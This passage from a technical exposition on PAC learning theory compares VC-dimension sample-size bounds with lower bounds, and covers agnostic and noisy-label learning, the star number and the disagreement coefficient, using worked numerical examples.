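The closed form is convenient, but for ε = 0.01 it requires about 82,800 examples, nearly three times the 29,500 found numerically. Splitting the left-hand side into equal halves raises the requirement to about 60,000, because the confidence term gets as large a share as the other term even though it needs only 3,058 examples. Replacing the exact solution of the remaining inequality with a formula raises the requirement further, to about 82,800.

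Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1989), in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, improve the constants without changing the guarantee, which still covers every consistent hypothesis. They make the ghost sample much larger than the real one. If a bad hypothesis errs on many points of the combined sample, the chance that all of them land in the ghost part is then close to e^(−εm), where the equal split gave only 2^(−εm/2). A larger combined sample has more patterns, but this matters less because only the logarithm of their number enters the result. For d > 1 they obtain the sufficient sample size

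m ≥ [2d ln(6/ε) + ln(2/δ)] / (ε(1 − √ε)).

This is about 14,800 in the running example, and solving the underlying inequality numerically gives about 13,200. Looseness in the proof therefore accounts for more than half of the 29,500 examples.

### A tailored argument for rectangles

A direct argument for a particular class and learner can give a much smaller bound. In the medium-build problem, suppose the learner outputs the smallest rectangle containing all the positive examples, or answers "no" everywhere if there are none. Blumer and colleagues show that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough for this rule.

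The output always lies inside the target rectangle, so it errs only on points of the target that it leaves out. If the target has probability at most ε, the error cannot exceed ε. Otherwise, we can draw a strip along the inside of each of the target's four sides and widen it until it has probability at least ε/4. The strips may overlap at the corners.

If the sample contains a point in every strip, the output extends into all four strips, so every point it leaves out lies in one of them, between the target's side and the sampled point. The part left out on each side has probability at most ε/4, so the total error is at most ε. This remains true even if P puts positive probability on a single line and a strip has probability well above ε/4, because the excess lies on the strip's inner edge, which the output always reaches.

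A sample of size m misses a given strip with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/4). By the union bound over the four strips, the failure probability is at most 4e^(−εm/4). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

For ε = δ = 0.01 the rule needs about 2,400 examples, while the general bound with d = 4 requires about 12,800. With the earlier figures of 10,000 men and δ = 0.05, the strip argument guarantees an error of at most 0.18 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent from the general bound.

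The improvement comes from the union bound, which here covers only four strips. These strips depend on P and the target but not on the sample, so the number of events does not grow with m and no log(1/ε) appears. The argument relies on the output lying inside the target, so it does not cover a learner that picks the largest consistent rectangle or an arbitrary consistent one.

In n dimensions there are 2n strips, and the requirement becomes (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ) examples. This replaces the log(1/ε) factor in the VC bound with one that grows with log n. The VC bound also applies to this learner, because the smallest rectangle is consistent with the sample, so the lower of the two figures always suffices.

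### Counting hypotheses or measuring dimension

For half-spaces on strings of n zeros and ones, the finite-class bound (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ) gives a sufficient sample size of order n² when ε and δ are fixed, and the VC bound reduces it to order n.

Because of the constants, this advantage is clear only for larger n. For n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01, the known limits on the size of the class put the counting bound somewhere between 344,000 and 694,000 examples. The closed form of the VC bound requires more, at 836,000, and the numerical solution requires fewer, at 282,000. For n = 1,000, counting requires at least 34.6 million examples, while the closed form requires 8.3 million and the numerical solution 2.8 million.

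The finite-class bound requires fewer examples than the VC bound when the class is close to the smallest size its VC dimension allows. A symmetric function on zeros and ones depends only on how many of the inputs are 1. With nine inputs there are ten possible counts, and so 2^10 = 1,024 such functions. They shatter any ten strings with different counts, so d is exactly 10, as in the running example. For ε = δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound requires only 1,154 examples, about a twenty-fifth of the VC figure. The growth function of this class never exceeds 1,024, but at m = 29,500 the estimate (2em/d)^d used in the VC proof is about 10^42.

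Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues generalise this in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. If ln |H| is at most a constant times d, any consistent learner for H uses a number of examples within a constant factor of the best possible. This applies to classes such as symmetric functions and monomials (rules that require certain inputs to be 1 and certain others to be 0). Proving it required a lower bound that holds for every learner.

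### What no learner can avoid

Blumer and colleagues prove a lower bound that depends only on ε and δ. For 0 < ε < 1/2 and 0 < δ < 1, any learner needs at least

((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ)

examples. The class must be non-trivial, which excludes a single rule and a pair of exactly opposite rules, since one example is enough to learn either of those.

The proof uses two hypotheses that agree on a point a and disagree on a point b. Let b have probability very slightly above ε, and let a have the rest. With probability about (1 − ε)^m, the sample consists entirely of copies of a. The learner then cannot tell which hypothesis is the target, and whatever it answers at b is wrong for one of them, which makes the error exceed ε. So (1 − ε)^m must be at most δ, which implies the stated bound. For ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 456 examples.

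For non-trivial classes of VC dimension 1, this obstacle alone determines how many examples are needed. In *The Exact Sample Complexity of PAC-learning Problems with Unit VC Dimension*, Goldberg (1996) constructs a learner for every such class that needs ln δ / ln(1 − ε) examples, the number needed to see the point b with probability 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.01 this is 459 examples, whereas the VC bound with d = 1 gives about 4,400. The construction relies on a complete description of how such classes can be structured, and Goldberg considers a similar description infeasible for higher VC dimensions.

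Richer classes need more data, because the learner has more to find out. Blumer and colleagues' own lower bound in terms of d puts equal probability on d shattered points and never exceeds d, however small ε is. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues make it grow with 1/ε by making most of the points rare. They prove that for d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, any learner needs at least

(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples.

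One of d shattered points, the common point, has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1, the rare points, share the remaining 8ε equally. In the running example, nine rare points share a probability of 8 per cent. A sample of size (d − 1)/(32ε) contains (d − 1)/4 draws of rare points on average. With probability at least 1 − e^(−1/12), or about 0.08, it includes at most half of the rare points.

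Suppose the target is chosen at random from all the labellings of the rare points. H contains a rule for each labelling because it shatters the set. The labels the learner has seen carry no information about the others, so on average it mislabels at least half of the unseen rare points. If at least half of the rare points are unseen, the learner mislabels on average at least a quarter of all the rare points, and its average error is at least a quarter of 8ε, or 2ε. Some fixed target must give an error at least as large as this average.

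The error never exceeds 8ε, assuming the learner labels the common point correctly, so an average error of 2ε cannot come from only a few very bad samples. If the error is above ε with probability p, the average is less than 8εp + ε(1 − p), so p must be greater than 1/7. The overall probability of failure is therefore more than 0.08/7, or about 0.011, which explains the restriction to δ ≤ 1/100.

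The argument holds however much computing power the learner has, and even if it outputs a rule outside H. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues made no serious attempt to optimise the constant, and their formula gives only about 28 examples in the running example. Devroye and Lugosi improve the bound to (d − 1)/(12ε) for ε < 1/2 and δ < 1/20, which raises the figure to 75. They give each rare point a probability of 1/m, so a sample of size m misses at least a third of the rare points on average. Even with this constant, the bound in terms of d exceeds the two-point bound of 456 only when d is at least 56.

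Together the lower bounds show that every learner needs a number of examples of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

This is still the standard lower bound for the realisable case. The VC bound has the same form except that log(1/ε) multiplies d. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) takes the lower bound as its starting point for a setting where the target may lie outside H.

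### Constants and the logarithm

In the running example, the VC bound requires 29,500 examples and the lower bound is 456, a ratio of about 65. With all constants set to 1 and natural logarithms, the lower bound becomes (10 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 1,460, and the upper bound becomes (10 × 4.6 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 5,070. The logarithm therefore accounts for a factor of about 3.5. The remaining factor of about 19 comes from the constants, which make the upper bound 5.8 times larger and the lower bound 3.2 times smaller.

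The constants therefore matter more than the logarithm at this accuracy, but the logarithm's effect grows as ε shrinks. By the same calculation, the logarithm accounts for a factor of about 9.8 at ε = 0.000001. The table gives the bounds for d = 10 and δ = 0.01 at three accuracies.

| ε | Closed form | VC bound, solved numerically | Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, solved numerically | Lower bound for any learner |
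|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,600 | 2,200 | 1,040 | 41 |
| 0.01 | 82,800 | 29,500 | 13,200 | 456 |
| 0.001 | 1,093,000 | 367,000 | 159,000 | 4,600 |

Each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the lower bound by about 10 or 11 and the VC bound by about 13, so the VC bound rises from 53 to 65 to 80 times the lower bound.

A different learner can stop this growth, though better constants alone cannot. Hanneke proved that a suitable majority vote matches the order of the lower bound for every class, but the constant in that proof is 1,800, and the guarantee requires a sample of about 3.1 million in the running example. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) reduces the requirement to about 14,750 for another learner without the logarithm, slightly more than the 13,200 that suffice for any consistent hypothesis. At ε = 0.001, that learner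 has the smaller requirement, about 147,000 examples compared with about 159,000 for an arbitrary consistent learner.

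## Why is the rate 1/m, and what changes when no hypothesis is exactly right?

The VC bound shrinks roughly like 1/m, whereas most statistical estimates improve only like 1/√m. To halve the margin of error, for example, a pollster has to interview four times as many people. The VC bound shrinks faster because the number of mistakes has a small variance when a hypothesis rarely errs.

### Rare mistakes vary little

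A single hypothesis with error p, fixed before the draw, makes pm mistakes on average on m examples. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)m), which is close to √(pm) when p is small. With 10,000 examples and p = 1/4, the average is 2,500 mistakes and the standard deviation is about 43. An observed error rate of 25 per cent therefore locates the true error only to within about 0.4 percentage points, and this margin shrinks like 1/√m.

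If a hypothesis has a true error rate of p = 0.001, it makes 10 mistakes on average in 10,000 examples, and the probability that it makes none is about one in 22,000. If p = 0.0001, it makes one mistake on average, and the probability of none is 37 per cent. Zero observed mistakes therefore rule out error rates far above 1/m, but not those near 1/m. With a hundred times as many examples, the smallest error rate we can rule out falls by a factor of a hundred, while the margin around an observed error rate of 25 per cent falls only by a factor of ten.

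A guarantee for a whole class has to allow for rarer accidents, because it must hold for every pattern the class can produce on the sample and the ghost sample. Suppose we want to exclude accidents of probability e^(−L), where L = ln(N/δ) and N is the number of patterns. Such an accident moves the number of mistakes by √L standard deviations, up to a constant factor, so the observed and true error rates differ by about √(pL/m). If the observed rate is zero, this difference is p. The condition p ≤ √(pL/m) then simplifies to p ≤ L/m, which is the form of the VC bound.

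### The relative-deviation inequality

Vapnik turned this reasoning into a theorem, which Blumer and colleagues quote from a book of 1982. The version here comes from Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*. Write êr(h) for the fraction of the sample that h mislabels, and let

r = (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) / m.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h in H satisfies

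er(h) − êr(h) ≤ 2√(r · er(h)).

The deviation is "relative" because the inequality measures it against √er(h), which is proportional to the standard deviation when the error is small.

The proof again uses a ghost sample and random swaps between paired points. A swap changes the difference between the two halves' mistake counts only if the hypothesis errs on exactly one point of the pair. If the hypothesis makes l mistakes on the 2m points, at most l pairs can change the difference, so it is typically of order √l rather than √m. Once the difference is divided by √l, the same tail bound holds for every pattern of mistakes on the 2m points, and a union bound over these patterns completes the proof.

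The older proofs assumed without proof that a binomial count reaches its mean with probability greater than 1/4 whenever that mean is above 1. Cortes and colleagues could find no proof of this in the machine-learning literature before Greenberg and Mohri's in 2013.

The inequality has er(h) on both sides. Solving it as a quadratic in √er(h) gives

er(h) ≤ êr(h) + 2√(r · êr(h)) + 4r.

If the hypothesis makes no mistakes on the sample, only 4r remains. This has the same order as the VC bound, d log(m/d)/m, with a constant about 1.4 times larger. If the observed error stays fixed at a nonzero value as m grows, the middle term dominates 4r and the rate is 1/√m, up to the logarithm.

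The table compares this with an additive bound, which allows the same deviation for every hypothesis. The additive figures use the explicit inequality in *Lecture 4* (Krishnamurthy, 2017), a set of university lecture notes. Both columns are for rectangles in the plane, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Mistakes on the sample | Observed error | Relative-deviation bound | Additive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
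| 0 | 0% | 1.7% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.8% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 33.2% | 35.2% |

The VC bound no longer applies if the hypothesis makes even one mistake on the sample, but a single mistake hardly changes the guarantee. The middle term is larger than 4r only when the observed error exceeds 4r, which in this example means about 170 mistakes. With fewer mistakes, the guarantee is still of the same order as the fast rate.

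*A theory of shape regularity for local regression maps* (2025) also gives a simpler form with no square root, er(h) ≤ 2êr(h) + 4r. Cortes and colleagues show that if we replace the factor 2 with 1 + v, for any v > 0, the remaining term is 4r(1 + v)/v. So we can get the 1/m rate at any observed error if we accept a bound slightly above a fixed multiple of that error. The extra term grows as the multiple approaches 1, and for v = 0.1 it is 44r.

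### What the slower rate costs

In the running example, with d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the VC bound requires about 29,500 examples. Suppose instead that no hypothesis in H is perfect and the learner's error must come within ε of the lowest in H. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM), which outputs a hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the sample, has an error that exceeds the lowest in H by at most twice the largest additive deviation between sample error and true error. Krishnamurthy's inequality then requires about 15 million examples, roughly 500 times as many. The change from 1/ε to 1/ε² accounts for a factor of 100, and the rest comes from constants and logarithms.

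Blumer and colleagues compare the two kinds of bound for half-spaces and note that the slower one is more robust, because it gives an accurate estimate of any half-space's true error from its observed error, even if no half-space fits the sample perfectly because of noise or a badly chosen class.

Even when a learner makes a few mistakes on the sample, the number of examples it needs can still grow like 1/ε, up to a logarithm. Blumer and colleagues use Vapnik's inequality to derive a condition on the sample size under which every hypothesis with an observed error of at most ε/2 has a true error of at most ε. In the running example, this condition requires about 196,000 examples, nearly seven times the figure for a perfect fit.

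### The agnostic case

In the agnostic case, let L* be the lowest error of any hypothesis in H. The learner must output a hypothesis with error at most L* + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every joint distribution of points and labels.

When no hypothesis is exactly right, no learner can avoid the 1/ε² growth in sample size. Suppose P produces only one point, and its label is "yes" with probability either 0.505 or 0.495. Predicting the wrong label adds one percentage point of error. In m examples, the average numbers of "yes" labels in the two cases differ by 0.01m, while the standard deviation is about √m/2. The best strategy, predicting the majority label, needs about 54,000 examples to choose correctly with probability 0.99. In the realisable case, the corresponding two-point problem required only about 456.

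Ben-David and colleagues trace how the upper bound came to match. The early results of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and later of Haussler, gave ERM a sample complexity of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². A technique called chaining, most notably in Talagrand's work of 1994, removed the logarithm and left

(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

which is optimal for any learner, including improper ones. With all constants set to 1, this is about 146,000 examples in the running example.

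Chaining replaces the single union bound over all patterns with a series of approximations. It first compares a few widely spaced hypotheses, then links each hypothesis to its nearest neighbour on finer and finer grids. If every hypothesis must differ from some grid member with probability at most p, the grid needs (1/p)^d members, up to constants, so the union bound contributes a factor of √(d log(1/p)). Neighbours this close make nearly the same mistakes, so the difference between their observed error rates has a standard deviation of only about √(p/m). For p = 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, the contributions √(p · d log(1/p)/m) shrink so fast that their sum is of order √(d/m), because the coarse grids dominate and log(1/p) is a constant for them.

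This saving does not carry over to the realisable case. There the error we want to exclude is about d/m, so the relevant grid is fine, with about (m/d)^d members. The logarithm of that number is d log(m/d), and no term from the coarser grids is large enough to outweigh it. ERM therefore attains the optimal order in the agnostic case, where learning is harder, but not always in the realisable one.

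The two cases are the ends of a range. If L* is small but positive, the best possible excess over L* is of order

√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) constructs a learner that attains the optimal rate at every fixed L*, from the realisable rate at L* = 0 to the usual agnostic rate. ERM is optimal in the agnostic case when judged at the worst L*, but *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) shows that it is suboptimal when the rate is stated as a function of L*. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) draws the same distinction.

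### What realisability contributes

The 1/m rate depends on how many errors the hypothesis makes on the sample, and only indirectly on whether the target belongs to H. The VC bound holds for any target, in H or not.

A learner can therefore use the bound without knowing whether the problem is realisable. If some rectangle fits all 10,000 examples in the medium-build problem, its error is at most 1.2 per cent with the usual confidence, even if the true boundary is an oval. If no rectangle fits them all, the relative-deviation inequality applies instead.

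Realisability matters for planning because it guarantees, before the learner has seen any data, that a consistent hypothesis will exist at every sample size. Without it, perfect fits disappear as m grows. For example, if every rectangle has an error above 2 per cent, the probability that any of them fits 10,000 examples perfectly is less than one in 10^13. A perfect fit to a large sample is therefore evidence that H contains a good approximation to the target, but not that it contains the target itself.

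### Noisy labels

The same argument covers labels that are partly random. Blumer and colleagues replace the distribution over points and the fixed target with a single distribution over pairs of a point and a label, so the same point can appear once with "yes" and once with "no". The error region of h becomes the set of pairs whose label disagrees with h. Two hypotheses that agree on a set of points also disagree with the same pairs formed from those points, so there are no more patterns than before. Cortes and colleagues state the zero-mistake bound directly in this setting.

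The error now means the probability of disagreeing with a fresh noisy label. If noise flips every label independently with probability η below 1/2, a hypothesis that disagrees with the clean target with probability q has noisy error

η + (1 − 2η)q.

When labels are noisy at rate η, every rule has error at least η. If η is above 2 per cent, the earlier figure for rectangles applies, so the probability that any rectangle fits 10,000 examples perfectly is below one in 10^13. A perfect fit in a class of small VC dimension is therefore evidence that the labels contain little noise. Classes that easily fit noisy labels, such as large neural networks trained on random labels, are so rich that the bound cannot fall below the noise rate.

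With uniform noise, the hypothesis that best predicts noisy labels is also the closest to the clean target. This can fail if the noise depends on the point, for instance if people often mislabel cases near the boundary. A mistake in a very noisy region then adds little to the noisy error, which is the only error the VC bound limits, but counts in full against the clean target. Blumer and colleagues cite an argument by Angluin and Laird that the clean target is sometimes the more appropriate goal, with an example in which the two goals conflict.

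Noise need not slow the rate to 1/√m if one label is clearly more likely than the other at every point. Massart's bounded-noise condition requires that H contain the rule that always predicts the more likely label, and that this label have probability at least (1 + b)/2 at every point, for some margin b. A hypothesis whose error exceeds the best by e then differs from the best rule with probability at most e/b. On m examples, it makes m·e more mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of at most about √(m·e/b), so random variation can mask the difference only while e is below roughly 1/(bm). Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), in *Localization of VC Classes*, cite a bound for ERM of order (d log(b²m/d) + log(1/δ))/(bm). If the labels are right 90 per cent of the time, b is 0.8, and the noise slows learning only slightly. The realisable case is b = 1. When b = 0, the 1/√m rate returns even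 though the best rule is in H. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke also show that for margins strictly between 0 and 1, how fast ERM learns depends not only on the VC dimension but also on how many distinguishable hypotheses lie close to the best rule.

### Deterministic labels outside the class

In the noise-free setting between the realisable and agnostic cases, a fixed function determines every label but need not belong to H. Ben-David and Urner motivate this setting with data that has very many features. Together, the features may almost fully determine the right label, even though the rule is too complex for any class the learner would choose.

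Ben-David and Urner (2014), in *The Sample Complexity of Agnostic Learning Under Deterministic Labels*, found that when each label is certain but no hypothesis is exactly right, the fast rate returns only for some classes. For every d, some classes of VC dimension d need only about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and others need order d/ε². For some classes, an improper learner succeeds with about d/ε examples, while every proper learner, including every ERM, needs order d/ε².

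A domain of two points illustrates this gap. Let the true labels be "yes" on one point and "no" on the other, and let H contain only "always yes" and "always no". If the points have probabilities 0.505 and 0.495, a proper learner has to find out which point is more common. This is the earlier coin problem, and it takes about 54,000 examples. An improper learner can memorise both labels after a handful of examples and make no mistakes.

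How far memorising helps depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of points on which two of its members differ. K is at least d, because members of H that label a shattered set in opposite ways differ on all of it. For finite K, Ben-David and Urner proved an upper bound of order K/ε, up to logarithms, while the only known lower bound was the realisable one. Ben-David and colleagues later reduced the dependence on K to a cube root. Up to logarithmic factors, and with δ fixed, their sample complexity is

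K^(1/3) d^(2/3) / ε.

For K = 1,000, the factor that depends on the diameter is 10 instead of 1,000. For every d and every sufficiently large K, there are classes for which no learner does better than this order.

Their learner uses ERM to find a hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the sample, then replaces that hypothesis's prediction at every sampled point with the label from the sample. For a class of two hypotheses that differ on 1,000 points, their explicit formula gives about 36,000 examples for ε = δ = 0.01, fewer than the 54,000 that any learner needs when labels are random.

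The cube root comes from balancing two limits on m in the lower bound. We spread a small probability q over K rare points and fix each label in advance by tossing a coin with a slight bias γ, whose direction is hidden from the learner. Predicting against the bias adds about qγ to the error, so we set qγ to a multiple of ε. A sample of size m contains about qm rare points, and each new one provides about γ² units of information about the direction. The learner therefore cannot reliably infer the direction while qmγ², or roughly εγm, is below a constant. Memorising qm of the K labels must also reduce the error by less than about qγ, which requires qm to be below about γK, and hence m below about γ²K/ε. The two limits, 1/(εγ) and γ²K/ε, are equal when γ is about K^(−1/3), and both are then K^(1/3)/ε.

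Ignoring constants and logarithms, this improves on the agnostic rate only if K is below about d/ε³. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this limit is about ten million points. For larger K, the learner sees too few of the rare points more than once, so memory doesn't help.

If K is infinite, every learner needs at least order log(1/δ)/ε² examples, and for every d some classes need the full agnostic (d + log(1/δ))/ε². The VC dimension can still overstate the number of examples needed. For example, the class of half-lines whose labels may be changed at up to 100 points shatters any 201 points, since "always yes" or "always no" is wrong on at most 100 of them. Undoing the changes, which affect only a bounded number of points per hypothesis, reduces the VC dimension to 1.

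Ben-David and colleagues show that this smaller dimension, the lowest obtainable by making a bounded number of changes to each hypothesis, controls the 1/ε² term in their upper bound. The number of changes affects only a term of order 1/ε. The matching lower bound uses another quantity, the largest number of arbitrarily large blocks of points that H can label independently, with one label per block. Both quantities are 1 for the altered half-lines, but it is an open question whether they are equal for every class.

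## Do all consistent hypotheses really suffer the logarithm?

The VC bound for consistent hypotheses contains a logarithm that the lower bound for learners in general lacks. For half-lines, the logarithm comes only from the method of proof, because the error regions of bad half-lines overlap heavily. For many other classes, some consistent hypotheses have errors large enough that the bound needs the logarithm.

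### Collecting a hundred points

Take a domain of 100 equally likely points. Let H consist of the 100 single-point rules, each of which answers "yes" at one point and "no" everywhere else, together with the rule that always answers "no", which is the target. No rule in H answers "yes" at two points, so the VC dimension is 1.

Each single-point rule has an error of 1 per cent and stays consistent until its own point turns up in the sample. The version space therefore contains a wrong rule until all 100 points have turned up. Probabilists call the wait for this the coupon collector's problem, after someone who gets a random coupon in every packet and wants the full set. While k points are still missing, a draw produces one of them with probability k/100, so the next new point takes 100/k draws on average. The total is

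100 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 draws.

A single-point rule fixed in advance fits the sample for only 100 draws on average. With K points instead of 100, each wrong rule has error ε = 1/K, and the last one to be ruled out fits the sample for about K ln K = (1/ε) ln(1/ε) draws, where ln(1/ε) is the logarithm in the VC bound.

The union bound is nearly tight here because the error regions of the single-point rules do not overlap. After 917 draws, the survival probabilities of the 100 rules add up to 1 per cent, and the probability that at least one rule survives is almost the same. When ε = δ = 0.01, the best learner for a class of VC dimension 1 needs half as many examples, 459.

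A learner that answers "no" everywhere until it sees a "yes" makes no mistakes in this example, so the logarithm comes from choosing badly within the version space. Choosing at random does not avoid it. After 300 draws, about five points are still missing on average, and a uniformly random member of the version space is wrong about four times in five. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for when each example is a whole list of labelled points. There, a uniformly random consistent rule can need more examples than necessary by a logarithmic factor that depends on the length of the lists, while the number an optimal learner needs does not depend on the length.

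### The star number

The example works because each of the 100 points has its own rival to the target, a rule that differs from the target on that point alone. The star number s measures how many points can have such rivals in a class H. It is the largest number of points x₁, …, x_s for which H contains a hypothesis h₀, called the centre, and rivals h₁, …, h_s such that each h_i differs from h₀ at x_i and at none of the other listed points. Outside the list, the rivals may differ from the centre in any way. Such a set of points is called a star set, and s is infinite if star sets can be arbitrarily large.

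Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, introduced the star number to study learners that choose which examples they want labelled, and worked out its value for several classes. Half-lines have star number 2 because, of any three points, at least two lie on the same side of the centre's threshold, and a half-line that differs from the centre on the farther of these also differs on the nearer. Intervals and axis-parallel rectangles have an infinite star number because they can shrink to a single point.

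Half-spaces in two or more dimensions also have an infinite star number. In the plane, place any number of points on a circle and let the centre hypothesis be a half-plane that misses the circle. Each point's rival is a half-plane that contains that point and none of the others.

Intervals of length at least w, on the domain from 0 to 1, lie in between. Points spaced slightly more than w/2 apart form a star set, because an interval of length w centred on one of them contains none of the others. Hanneke and Yang show that s is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2. For w = 0.1, s is between 20 and 22, although the VC dimension is 2.

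The star number is never smaller than the VC dimension, because every shattered set is a star set. Even when finite, it can be far larger. For half-spaces on strings of 100 zeros and ones, d is at most 101, but a flat boundary can separate any single corner of the 100-dimensional cube from the rest, so s is 2^100. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes the classes with finite star number as very limited.

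### Either 1/m or log(m)/m

A short argument shows that a finite star number removes the logarithm of m. The disagreement region of the version space is the set of points on which at least two of its members differ. The target and every consistent hypothesis belong to the version space, so a consistent hypothesis can make mistakes only in this region.

Draw m + 1 examples and set one aside at random. Its point lies in the disagreement region left by the other m only if some hypothesis agrees with the target on those m points and differs from it on the one set aside. The points in the draw with this property form a star set centred on the target, so there are at most s of them. The example set aside is one of them with probability at most s/(m + 1), so the average probability of the disagreement region is also at most s/(m + 1). Consistent hypotheses err only inside that region, so the expected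 error of even the worst one has the same bound. For half-lines the bound is 2/(m + 1), which is almost exactly the average size of the gap between the two sampled points nearest the target's threshold when P is uniform.

If s is much larger than d, this bound is poor. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proved a sharper one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent hypothesis h satisfies, up to a constant factor,

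er(h) ≤ (1/m) · ( d log(min(s, m)/d) + log(1/δ) ),

where each logarithm counts as at least 1. For infinite s, this is the VC bound again. For finite s, the logarithm stops growing once m reaches s. The constants in the proof are so large that, for half-lines and δ = 0.05, the explicit version improves on the ordinary VC bound only when m exceeds 10^50. The theorem is therefore useful for the rate at which the error shrinks, and hardly ever for computing a sample size.

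Hanneke also turned the coupon example into a lower bound for every class. For a given ε, the construction uses a star set of about 1/ε points, or of s points if s is smaller, and takes its centre as the target. All but one of the points get probability ε each, and the last gets the remaining probability. If any of the k points with probability ε is missing from the sample, its rival is consistent and has error at least ε.

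The wait for all k points is on average (1/ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), which is at least ln(k)/ε. The waits between successive new points are independent, and their variances add up to less than π²/(6ε²). By Chebyshev's inequality, the total wait falls short of its average by more than π/(√3·ε), about 1.8/ε, with probability below 1/2. For k ≥ 48, ln k is more than twice 1.8, so with probability above 1/2 the wait is at least ln(k)/(2ε). Solving for ε shows that, at sample size m, some consistent hypothesis has with probability above 1/2 an error of at least about

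ln(min(s − 1, m)) / (4m).

The proof requires m ≥ 48 and s ≥ 57, but smaller values change only the constant.

No learner can avoid error terms of order d/m and log(1/δ)/m. So, in the worst case over P and the target, the largest error in the version space is at least of order (d + log min(s, m) + log(1/δ))/m and at most of the order of Hanneke's upper bound. For a fixed class and δ, both bounds shrink like 1/m as m grows if s is finite, and like log(m)/m if s is infinite. No class of finite VC dimension has a worst-case rate in between, such as log(log m)/m.

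Bousquet and colleagues also express these limits as sample sizes. For d = 10, ε = δ = 0.01 and infinite s, with all constants set to 1 and natural logarithms, the lower limit is about 1,920 examples and the upper limit is about 5,070. The corresponding lower limit for learners in general is 1,460.

### Equal d and s, different rates

The gap between the two limits cannot be closed using d and s alone, because classes with the same d and s can have different rates. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke compare two classes on a domain of s points. The first contains every rule that answers "yes" on at most d of the points. The second contains every rule that answers "yes" on at most one point outside a fixed set of d − 1 points, which it may label in any way. Both classes have VC dimension d and star number s. The worst consistent hypothesis has an error of order d log(min(s, m)/d)/m in the first class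 and only (d + log min(s, m))/m in the second. For d = 10, s = 1,000 and m above 1,000, the numerators are about 46 and 17.

The difference comes from how many mistakes a consistent hypothesis can make at once. Suppose the target labels every point "no". In the first class, a hypothesis can label d unseen points "yes", so each needs a probability of only ε/d for the total error to reach ε. There is room for d/ε points that rare, and all but a few of them must appear in the sample, which takes about (d/ε) ln(1/ε) draws. In the second class, a hypothesis can make only one mistake outside the special points. For that mistake alone to produce an error of ε, its point must have probability ε. There is room for only 1/ε such points, and seeing them all takes about (1/ε) ln(1/ε) draws. The special points add on the order of d/ε draws.

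The first class gives a concrete test of the VC bound. Take 990 equally likely points and rules with at most ten "yes" labels, so that d = 10, and let the target answer "no" everywhere. A consistent hypothesis can have an error above 1 per cent as long as ten points are missing from the sample. The average wait until fewer than ten are missing is

990 · (1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/990) ≈ 4,600 draws,

and it takes about 5,400 draws to reduce the probability of ten missing points to 1 per cent. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the VC bound requires 29,500 examples, and the bound of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues requires 13,200. So no guarantee that covers all consistent hypotheses of every class with d = 10 can reduce the second figure by much more than half. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) states the general result that for every d, and all ε and δ below 1/100, some class forces order (d ln(1/ε)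 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples on consistent learners in general.

Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke found a bound that distinguishes their two classes. It replaces d log(min(s, m)/d) with the logarithm of the growth function at min(s, m) points, which is lower for the second class because that class produces far fewer labellings. But the bound is still too high for a third class they give. This class has d − 1 separate segments, each with its own threshold, and a group of isolated points of which a rule may label at most one "yes". The thresholds produce many labellings but, as with half-lines, add no logarithm to the error. The true order of the error for this class is (d + log min(s, m))/m, while the bound gives d log(min(s, m)/d)/m.

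### When the distribution is not the worst one

The lower bounds use a P and a target chosen to make the error as large as possible. For an ordinary P, the logarithm can vanish even when s is infinite. The disagreement coefficient measures how close a given P and target come to the worst case.

Let B(r) be the set of hypotheses in H that differ from the target with probability at most r, and let DIS(B(r)) be its disagreement region, the set of points on which at least two members of B(r) differ. The disagreement coefficient θ(r₀) is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of

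P(DIS(B(r))) / r

over all r above r₀, or 1 if that is larger. It is small if the hypotheses near the target all make their mistakes in the same places, and large if they spread them over the domain. For the 100 equally likely points, every single-point rule belongs to B(0.01). These rules together cover the whole domain, so θ reaches 100. For half-lines under a continuous P, the members of B(r) differ only within probability r on either side of the target's threshold, so θ is at most 2.

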